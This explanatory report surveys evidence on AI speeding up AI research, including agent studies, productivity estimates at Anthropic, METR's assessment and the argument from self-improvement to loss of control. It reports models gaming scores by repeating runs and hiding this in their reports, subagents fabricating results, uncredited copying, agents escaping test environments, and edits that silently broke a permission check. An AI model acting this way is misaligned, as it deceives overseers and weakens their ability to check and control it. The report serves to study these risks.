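Both models also misreported their work. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final report, and Sol left them out of its report. Both models described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or already existed. Researchers had to check each result themselves, which uses up some of the time an AI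 researcher is supposed to save.

GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch had finished, and both had apparently seen the paper on SDPO, the human method, in training. Astra partly copied SDPO without acknowledging it and got the highest score of any model. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper.

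The test covers only one human method, which its inventors published after it worked. Other researchers may have used as much compute on ideas that failed, so a typical human team with 3,000 GPU-hours might not match SDPO either. Kirgis and colleagues also report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so its result may understate what Anthropic's models can do.

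### Answering an open question

Kirgis and colleagues used expert review instead of a fixed score. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results as if for a leading conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when tables of data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, full internet access, $3,000 for its own tokens and separate GPU credits.

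The agents did all the engineering except for fixing one bug in the harness, which people had to do. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two complete papers. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first hypotheses were similar to the authors' own early ideas. They dropped the ambitious ones after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and settled on weaker claims. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to an approach after five. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their token budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it instead used up the $3,000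 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly.

Two projects are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the papers' questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But the results didn't simply confirm the wider group's expectations. Beforehand, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on technical errors, and the median estimate of a paper's chance of earning at least a weak acceptance was 30%.

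Unlike Epoch, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Subagents made up or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which was told to check their work, caught every case. The choice of model can't fully explain the difference, since both studies tested Sol. In Epoch's test it concealed its repeated runs, but in the other study it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. This may be because Epoch's task had a score that repeated runs could raise, while a paper has to convince a reviewer.

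### Measuring judgement separately

Kirgis and colleagues attribute much of the failure to poor judgement. Anthropic has tried to measure judgement separately, using 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude in early 2026 when the researcher chose a direction that sent the work off course for a while. It showed several Claude models the session up to that point and asked them to suggest a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then decided whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

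This sample favours the model because it contains only moments when the person chose badly. Suppose such moments make up a tenth of all decisions, and the model wins 64% of them but only 20% of the rest. It would then win about 24% overall, and researchers who always followed its advice would do worse than if they made their own choices. The judge also knew how the person's choice had turned out, but nobody had tried the model's. Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. The rise from 51% to 64% is more meaningful because both models were tested on the same moments, but each figure has a standard error of about four points.

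A longer Anthropic project asked whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The floor is the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling is that of the strong model after training on correct answers. The measure of success is

$$\text{share of the gap recovered} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000. If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, for example, the researchers would have reached 64.6% and the agents 79.4%.

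The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, so this is the best result for AI on a fairly open problem. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and the agents may have found methods that suited the particular test. They also worked about ten times as many hours as two people work in a week. People had chosen the problem and defined success, so the agents didn't have to decide whether a result was good enough, which was the decision that Kirgis and colleagues' agents handled worst.

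Planning a project also takes judgement. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on Epoch AI's everyday work, including planning research projects, in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%. That average also covers tasks such as graphic design, so it doesn't show how good the research plans were.

### Why quick gains can add little in the long run

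Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model helps explain why agents can do so well at optimising code but so poorly at inventing methods. In the model, people can eventually find all the improvements, but an agent can find only a share $\lambda$ of them.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.3 and an agent searches ten times as fast as a person for the same money. Let one researcher-year of human work find 63% of all the improvements. The model then gives these shares:

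| Spending, in researcher-years | People alone | Agent alone | People, after an agent has found all it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 19% | 37% |
| 0.34 | 29% | 29% | 50% |
| 1 | 63% | 30% | 74% |
| 3 | 95% | 30% | 97% |

The agent leads at first, but people overtake it after about four months' worth of spending. Cunningham and Shetty see roughly this pattern in the RE-Bench results. The agent's contribution also shrinks, from 27 percentage points in the first row to less than two in the last, because people would have found most of the easy improvements anyway.

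Measured in time, the contribution stays the same. Once the agent has found its 30%, the share left after $x$ researcher-years of human work is

$$0.7\,e^{-x} = e^{-(x+0.36)}$$

The agent therefore saves people 0.36 researcher-years of work, or about four months. This head start stays constant because the agent doesn't make them any faster. With a longer reach ($\lambda = 0.9$), the head start would be 2.3 researcher-years.

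In March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty estimated from loose evidence that agents could advance well-studied optimisation problems by the equivalent of about a week to a month of professional work. Newer models can probably do more. The estimate also depends on the starting code, because few easy improvements remain once experts or earlier agents have worked on it. This is another reason not to expect Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up elsewhere. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to find more easy gains in harnesses than in pre-training, where testing whether a change works at full scale is slow and expensive.

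Agents could still sustain progress by themselves if the improvements they find extend their own reach far enough. Let $f(\lambda)$ be how densely improvements are packed at the agent's current limit, and $\beta$ how much each one extends that limit. The condition is

$$\beta f(\lambda) > 1$$

If the product is 0.8, an increase of 0.1 in reach leads to another of 0.08, then 0.064, and so on, and the increases total only 0.5. If the product is above 1, each increase is larger than the last. Cunningham and Shetty call this part of their model a proof of concept and have not estimated the product.

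Anthropic argues that the easy improvements matter more than this suggests. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. If Anthropic is right, an agent with poor judgement could still do a large part of the work. And because developers release better models every few months, a series of one-time jumps could look like smooth progress to outsiders.

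## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI development

Tests of single research tasks leave out what happens inside a company, where staff who work with agents still have to wait for chips, training runs and one another. For the feedback loop, what matters is how much faster a company's models improve than they would with the same people and chips but no help from AI. Nobody can observe the company without AI, so researchers use indirect measures. Counts of code are easy to collect but far from the quantity wanted, while the growth of the models' capabilities is much closer to it:

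| Measure | Recent figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Over 80% of merged code at Anthropic, May 2026 | How much time this saves |
| Code per engineer | 8 times the 2024 level at Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | Whether the extra code is useful |
| Self-reported output | Median of 4 times among 130 Anthropic staff, March 2026 | Whether people judge their own speed correctly |
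| Controlled trial | Open-source developers about 20% slower with AI, early 2025 | Newer models, and research work other than coding |
| Growth of a capability index | About 1.9 times the earlier rate at Anthropic since October 2025 | How much of the change AI caused |

### Counting code

Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%.

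The share of code that Claude writes doesn't show how much time the engineers save. Suppose they used to spend half their time coding, and Claude now writes 80% of the code. If this takes them no time, they save 40% of their working time and get the same work done 1.67 times as fast. If directing and checking Claude takes half as long as writing that code themselves, they get the work done only 1.25 times as fast.

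Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people produce very low-value code with little effort. One reader objected that developers at good companies are responsible for the code they merge, so its quality shouldn't fall much. But code can pass review and still have little value if it does a job that nobody would have bothered with before.

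Output per engineer at least measures a change in quantity. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. The company calls this almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain. Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what it would imply if the new code were as good and as concise as the old (Kwa (2026)). In the simplest version, a researcher's output $Y$ depends on the amount of code $q_c$ and of everything else $q_o$:

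$$Y = q_c^{\,\beta}\, q_o^{\,1-\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code output rises by a factor $M$ and AI helps with nothing else, uplift is $M^\beta$. With $M = 8$ and half the time spent coding, uplift is about 2.8. The result depends strongly on the assumed share, since 30% would give 1.9 and 70% would give 4.3.

How easily code can replace other research work matters surprisingly little. Kwa varied this elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, while keeping the eightfold rise and the 50% share:

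| $\sigma$ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers spend less of their time coding once coding gets faster, so producing eight times as much code requires a very large speed-up in coding. If code is a good replacement, they spend most of the day coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects nearly cancel when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4 ($e^2$), which is close to 8.

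The assumption that new code is like old code is harder to defend. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. People also write code they hardly need. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete redo of a project's statistical method for one check.

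Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the rise. Code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, and AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

### Asking people, and testing them

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about 4 times. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most barely useful code. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower but finds the overall claim plausible.

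Taken literally, a fourfold productivity gain would mean that Anthropic was indifferent between its current situation and one in which its technical staff had no AI but did four hours of work in every hour, as Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains. That work includes meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. Redwood's author thought so large an effect very unlikely.

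METR's trial gives a reason to doubt such answers. Sixteen experienced open-source developers did tasks with or without AI, chosen at random for each task. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. They therefore overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, which would turn a true uplift of 2.7 into a reported 4. Nobody knows whether Anthropic's staff make the same error, since they have far better models than the developers in the trial and more practice with them.

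METR (2026) also criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had used to argue that its February models posed very little risk from automated research. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way the questions were framed, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence.

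Reported uplift at Anthropic has risen quickly. *wunan's Shortform* cites an earlier survey of heavy users with a median uplift of 2 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in October 2026 staff estimated an average uplift of about 12 times for their own work with the best internal model. The October estimates came from informal Slack polls answered with emoji. The samples and questions differ, so the two figures don't measure a sixfold rise, but a constant tendency to exaggerate could not produce the increase.

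Kwa reports that METR could not run a new trial to check this because developers now want to use AI so much. METR surveyed a wide range of engineers and researchers instead, and respondents reported an average uplift of around 2. Refusals to work without AI can also bias a trial, because the people who benefit most from AI have the most reason to refuse. Comparing this year's model with last year's, rather than with no AI, might avoid some refusals. It would also come closer to measuring the benefit of a slightly better model, which Cunningham and colleagues want to know for their growth model.

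Even a perfect trial of individual developers would not measure delays elsewhere in the company. An engineer who can now prepare ten experiments in the time one used to take may have only enough chips to run two.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Measuring the models themselves takes those delays into account. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to measure the pace of progress inside an AI company.

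METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time researchers at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to those models. METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during discussions with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

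The main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted one trend to Anthropic's models from March 2024 to October 2025 and another to its later models. The later trend was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) reads the later trend on METR's chart as a rise of about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year for the earlier trend.

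The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions that turn benchmark results into an index. When METR varied its analysis, for instance by assuming a different spread of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa notes that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

The figure was 1.4 when the analysis included models from all developers. METR offers two possible reasons. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the earlier models were better than their scores suggest, part of the measured acceleration did not happen.

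Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times. They based this on interviews and other internal evidence as well as on AECI. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the team had not expected a large acceleration, so the result doesn't seem to be wishful thinking. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

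The restriction to well-specified tasks matters. One study listed in METR's *Notes* found that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. Anthropic's models are also nearing full marks on many of its benchmarks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure in public models.

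### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It calls this estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas with AI. But AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

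Several other explanations could account for some of the change, including a single large jump. Anthropic's Mythos models were a new and more capable class, and a straight line fitted through data with such a jump looks steeper than the real trend. Mowshowitz thinks one could argue from public models alone for a jump with no lasting change of pace, but the unreleased models make that hard to maintain. When dprkay redrew METR's chart with both a jump and a change of slope, the later slope was 1.63 or 1.69 times the earlier one, depending on when the change began.

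Another explanation is that Anthropic caught up with a method that OpenAI had adopted first. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's pace of progress on the public index roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Developers train these models with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents for that speed-up, because the agents weren't good enough then. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. On this account, each company sped up once, at different times, and AI assistance need not have caused either change.

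This fits the public data, and it may help explain why the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. But it had Anthropic's internal figures on reinforcement learning, which outsiders lack, and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for that conclusion, so outsiders can't tell how well the evidence answers nostalgebraist's objection.

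Hiring may have helped too. Of the 11 researchers METR quotes, one said it was probably the biggest factor and another called it one of the two biggest. A third favored a non-AI factor, which is redacted in the quote.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove details that could help other developers go faster. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but because of the redactions, readers can't see which bottlenecks METR examined.

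METR writes that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and agreed that the redactions made them harder to check. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, and METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this.

### Working back from a doubled pace

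Researchers are only one input to AI development, so if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version.

The calculation uses effective compute, which combines training compute with the efficiency of the algorithms. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the gain between two models as the factor by which developers would have had to increase compute to match the newer model with the older algorithms. Doubling the compute and doubling the efficiency therefore gives a fourfold gain. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add up. Suppose algorithms used to supply a share $s$ of the growth, and the overall pace rises by a factor $p$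 while compute grows as before. Algorithmic progress must then speed up by

$$a = \frac{p - 1 + s}{s}$$

With $p = 2$, this is 3 if algorithms supplied half the growth and 2.5 if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra also estimates about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two are about equally important, so with compute fixed, progress rises with the square root of labour. Making algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. If labour has weight $\alpha$, making progress $a$ times as fast takes $a^{1/\alpha}$ times as much.

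That is the uplift needed when the faster pace begins. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so uplift has to keep growing to maintain that pace. Cotra therefore suggests that the figure today may be about 10, but stresses that it could be much higher or lower.

The size of this last adjustment depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. Suppose algorithmic efficiency used to triple each year while research inputs also tripled, as in Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration. If efficiency now grows ninefold a year, inputs must grow ninefold too. If only labour can supply the extra growth, and labour has half the weight among inputs, an initial uplift of 4 must rise to 12 after six months and 36 after a year. If ideas don't get harder to find, the uplift stays at 4.

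The earlier steps are sensitive as well. This table starts from the upper end of Cotra's initial range and changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Uplift needed at the start |
|---|---|
| Pace doubled, algorithms half of past growth, labour half the weight | 9 |
| Algorithms two-thirds of past growth | 6.3 |
| AI caused only 80% of the extra progress | 6.8 |
| Pace 1.3 times as fast | 2.6 |
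| Pace 1.4 times as fast | 3.2 |
| Pace 3 times as fast | 25 |
| Labour one-third of the weight | 27 |

The square-root rule also assumes labour can replace experiments to a fair extent. If the two are strong complements, even unlimited labour may not double or triple algorithmic progress. A doubled pace would then have to come from something else, such as more compute for experiments. The calculation also treats twice the rise in AECI as twice the growth in effective compute. If a point on the index now takes a smaller increase in effective compute than it used to, all the required uplifts are too high.

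Cotra finds it striking that 10 is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report, but a rough calculation and an emoji poll could easily agree by chance. With the assumptions in the first row of the table, Kwa's estimated uplift of 2.5 would make overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast, which is the lower end of what METR considers plausible. Kwa's figure covers only coding, and part of the gap may be real change, because the data come from the second quarter of 2026, several months before the end of METR's assessment.

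Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a bubble in which every researcher experiences ten days for each day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring any number of people. If such gains compound, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, but that depends on how strongly AI progress feeds back into further progress, as well as on the current pace.

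### Anthropic's threshold

The measurement has practical consequences because Anthropic has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". It is part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models. In the version that took effect in July 2026, as Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold under two conditions:

- It observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
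- It can plausibly attribute this to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic's own assessment moved closer to a doubling between April and November. In April it described the effect of AI as "well short of" a sustained doubling. In August its public risk report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In early November, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet"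 the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra goes further and reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

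The published data can't settle whether the rate of progress has doubled, since the estimate of 1.9 has an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The policy's baseline is also the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, while METR's is the average trend from March 2024 to October 2025. METR says Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow in that period, in which case the ratio under the policy would be lower. However, the policy depends only on what the company observes or expects and what is plausible, so it doesn't require proof of a doubling. Because the measure is so uncertain, a company that waited for proof could pass the threshold long before acknowledging it.

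### Evidence from elsewhere, and data to release

Outsiders can also check whether researchers are making discoveries faster. METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush did this in August 2026 with public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Such records don't depend on companies sharing data, and anyone can check them. But discoveries can also become more frequent because more people are looking or because a field gets more computing power. AI also helps most in fields where results are easily checked, so a surge in solved mathematics problems wouldn't show that companies are developing models faster.

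OpenAI now publishes several internal measures besides the amount of code. Its November 2026 update to *Research acceleration* covers agent use relative to the cost of human labour, how researchers divide their time, the number of experiments and an OpenAI version of the capabilities index. In September, OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of code and agent use, because research has many possible bottlenecks. Spending on agents is especially hard to interpret because it could rise without any gain in output. On dprkay's reading of OpenAI's data, agent use by researchers at the 90th percentile doubled to $7,500 a day in about five weeks of the summer.

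Some of the most useful data would be simple to collect. Kwa's model needs the share of time researchers spend coding, before and after AI, and a measure of code that accounts for quality and length. METR wants staff surveys with larger samples, neutral framing and finer answer options, as well as other evidence that would show a change earlier. Cunningham and colleagues want a breakdown of research spending.

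Estimates of algorithmic progress would be more informative still, because they would replace the first step of Cotra's calculation with a measurement. But Anthropic redacted them, along with other material, for fear of helping competitors. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the company and read METR's full assessment. If members kept the details confidential, they could check METR's reasoning without giving other developers the information Anthropic wants to protect.

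## The argument from self-improvement to catastrophe

Faster AI development would worry few people if it only brought better products sooner. It worries many AI researchers, including some at the leading companies, because it is one step in a longer argument:

1. AI systems will do most AI research.
2. This will make AI progress much faster.
3. Safety testing, safety research and institutions will not keep pace.
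4. Flaws in one generation of models can pass to the next.
5. People may therefore lose control of very capable systems, or a small group that controls such systems may gain decisive power.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) treats the first four steps as possibilities. It warns that faster progress could lead to AI that helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons before people can measure those abilities or develop safeguards, but adds that progress could also slow down. Most critics accept some of the steps and doubt others.

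### Whether AI will do most of the research

Jack Clark of Anthropic argues that AI could already do much of the work of AI research. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Clark writes that many of a researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, take a person a few hours, and that agents can now work alone for that long. In a reply to a reader, Clark was very confident that AI can do the engineering but acknowledged that there is little evidence it can supply the rare insights that change a field. Clark expects major changes even without such insights, because companies would move faster and need less labour.

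CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop in July 2025 on how far the automation of research will go. According to its report *When AI Builds AI* (2026), some observers see the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. The experts who attended did not agree on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or level off.

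CSET also warns that new data may not settle the matter, because the two sides make different assumptions about how AI research works. If agents wrote 95% of a company's code, one side would conclude that the company had automated nearly everything, and the other that people still did the part that had always mattered. Even so, CSET considers the extreme scenarios plausible enough to justify preparing now.

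Researchers at AI companies take the idea more seriously than academics do. Researchers interviewed for The Attack Surface suggested that people who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies, and that company staff see progress first-hand. The first explanation would make the staff's confidence weak evidence, while the second would be a reason for outsiders to give it more weight.

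AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes a collection of specialised tools that people combine into automated workflows, and rejects the picture of a single machine that rewrites itself. But it predicts that research tasks will be comprehensively automated, and says only the timing is uncertain.

### How much faster progress could become

In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) relies on METR's finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, and calls the trend "incredibly dangerous". In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) accepts that a crude form of self-improvement has begun but points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares and had an interest in showing an acceleration. Even if the doubling is real, it doesn't show that the pace will keep rising.

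Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* gives a sense of the range. It starts from an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that better algorithms make a lab's compute go about four times as far each year. With many automated researchers, the yearly gain might become:

| Case | Yearly gain | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 4 times | 2.0 |
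| Most easy gains already found | 4.8 times | 2.3 |
| Twice the yearly gain | 8 times | 3.0 |
| Ten times the yearly gain | 40 times | 5.3 |

Hyperdimensional considers the last case unlikely. Even then, efficiency would double only about 2.7 times as often as it does now. In every case, staff would still compete for compute, and allocating it is a matter of office politics, which is harder to automate than coding. Some new research directions, such as robotics, may also need data that AI researchers can't collect by themselves.

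The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. The disagreement is about timing and odds, and a 20% chance within about two years would still justify a good deal of preparation.

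### Whether safeguards can keep up

Suppose a new generation of models takes a year to develop and three months to test for dangerous abilities. If development becomes twice as fast, the tests take up half the time between generations. If it becomes five times as fast, a generation takes 2.4 months, so the next model is ready before the tests of the previous one finish.

British public bodies think the problem has already begun. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially because risks now appear during development, before release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, reaches a similar conclusion and cites recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and accessed government systems.

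*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* expresses the concern as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control:

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

The gap between capability and control widens whenever capability grows faster. Whether the gap is widening doesn't settle whether it is dangerous, because existing safeguards may have some margin or may already be inadequate. Capability and control have no agreed units, so the formula can't show when control has become inadequate. Judging that requires specific evidence, such as how long tests take and whether people can stop a system in time.

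Competition makes the problem worse. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that market pressure may drive companies to delegate research to agents once agents can do it. Competition also penalises safeguards that use computing resources. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds a compute overhead of about 20%. If this applied to all its research, the same chips would do about 17% less work, giving an advantage to a competitor without such monitoring.

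Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make the main argument that there will be more time. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast its effects arrive will depend mostly on changes in people and organisations. They take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They also call for institutional reform and a more resilient society, and consider resilience the most neglected defence.

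Anthropic agrees that effects will be slow in much of the outside world. More intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, for example, or bring an election forward. But *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the most advanced systems will first be used inside the companies that build them. Research there can speed up before hospitals or schools adopt anything. Companies have slow procedures too, and Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. But a company can change its procedures much faster than a country can, so the case for slow effects is weaker for AI research than for the economy.

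### Whether AI will speed up safety research equally

AI could also help with safety, which would weaken the third step of the argument. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI says it plans to work on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) together with its automated researcher.

How much this helps depends on whether anyone can check the results:

| Safety task | What can be checked | What needs judgement |
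|---|---|---|
| Finding security flaws in software | Whether an attack works | Which flaws matter most |
| Reducing a known bad behaviour | Whether it occurs less often in tests | Whether the tests cover real use |
| Using a weak model to supervise a strong one | Accuracy on questions with known answers | Whether the method works when nobody knows the answers |
| Predicting how a more capable successor will behave | Little until the successor exists | Which evidence from current models still applies |
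| Deciding whether a model is safe enough | Whether it passed the agreed tests | Whether those tests are sufficient |

AI has already achieved a lot in the first of these. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. It found them faster than people could fix them. Anthropic's agents also did very well at getting a weak model to supervise a strong one, using scoring rules that people had written.

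Capabilities research probably produces more easily checked results, such as lower loss or a faster kernel, than safety research does. Suppose 80% of capabilities research and 50% of safety research is easy to check, and AI makes that work ten times as fast without changing the rest. Capabilities research would then become about 3.6 times as fast and safety research only about 1.8 times as fast, so safety research would fall behind.

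These shares are invented, and companies can influence the outcome. Engineers who no longer need to write code could spend their time on the safety questions that need judgement, and companies could give safety teams more compute. But Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If that continues, safety research will fall behind unless companies deliberately put more people and resources into it.

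### How flaws could pass to the next generation

Anthropic worries that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors. Whether it becomes more frequent depends on how much misbehaviour each generation adds and how much testing removes. Suppose 0.1% of a model's actions are harmful, and without testing each successor would misbehave 1.5 times as often as the model before it. After ten generations, the rate falls to about 0.035% if testing removes 40% of the harmful behaviour in each generation, but rises to about 0.6% if testing removes only 20%.

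Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied inheritance in agents' code in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (October 2026). They had language models repeatedly edit small programs that check whether an agent has permission to act. The starting programs were correct, and the editing models did not change.

One program checked permission before every action. To save time, an editor made it remember the answer and check again only when the permission's version number changed. The edited program passed every test. The researchers then changed the rules so that permission also depended on a grant from elsewhere. Withdrawing that grant didn't change the version number, so the edited program kept acting without permission, while the original still worked correctly.

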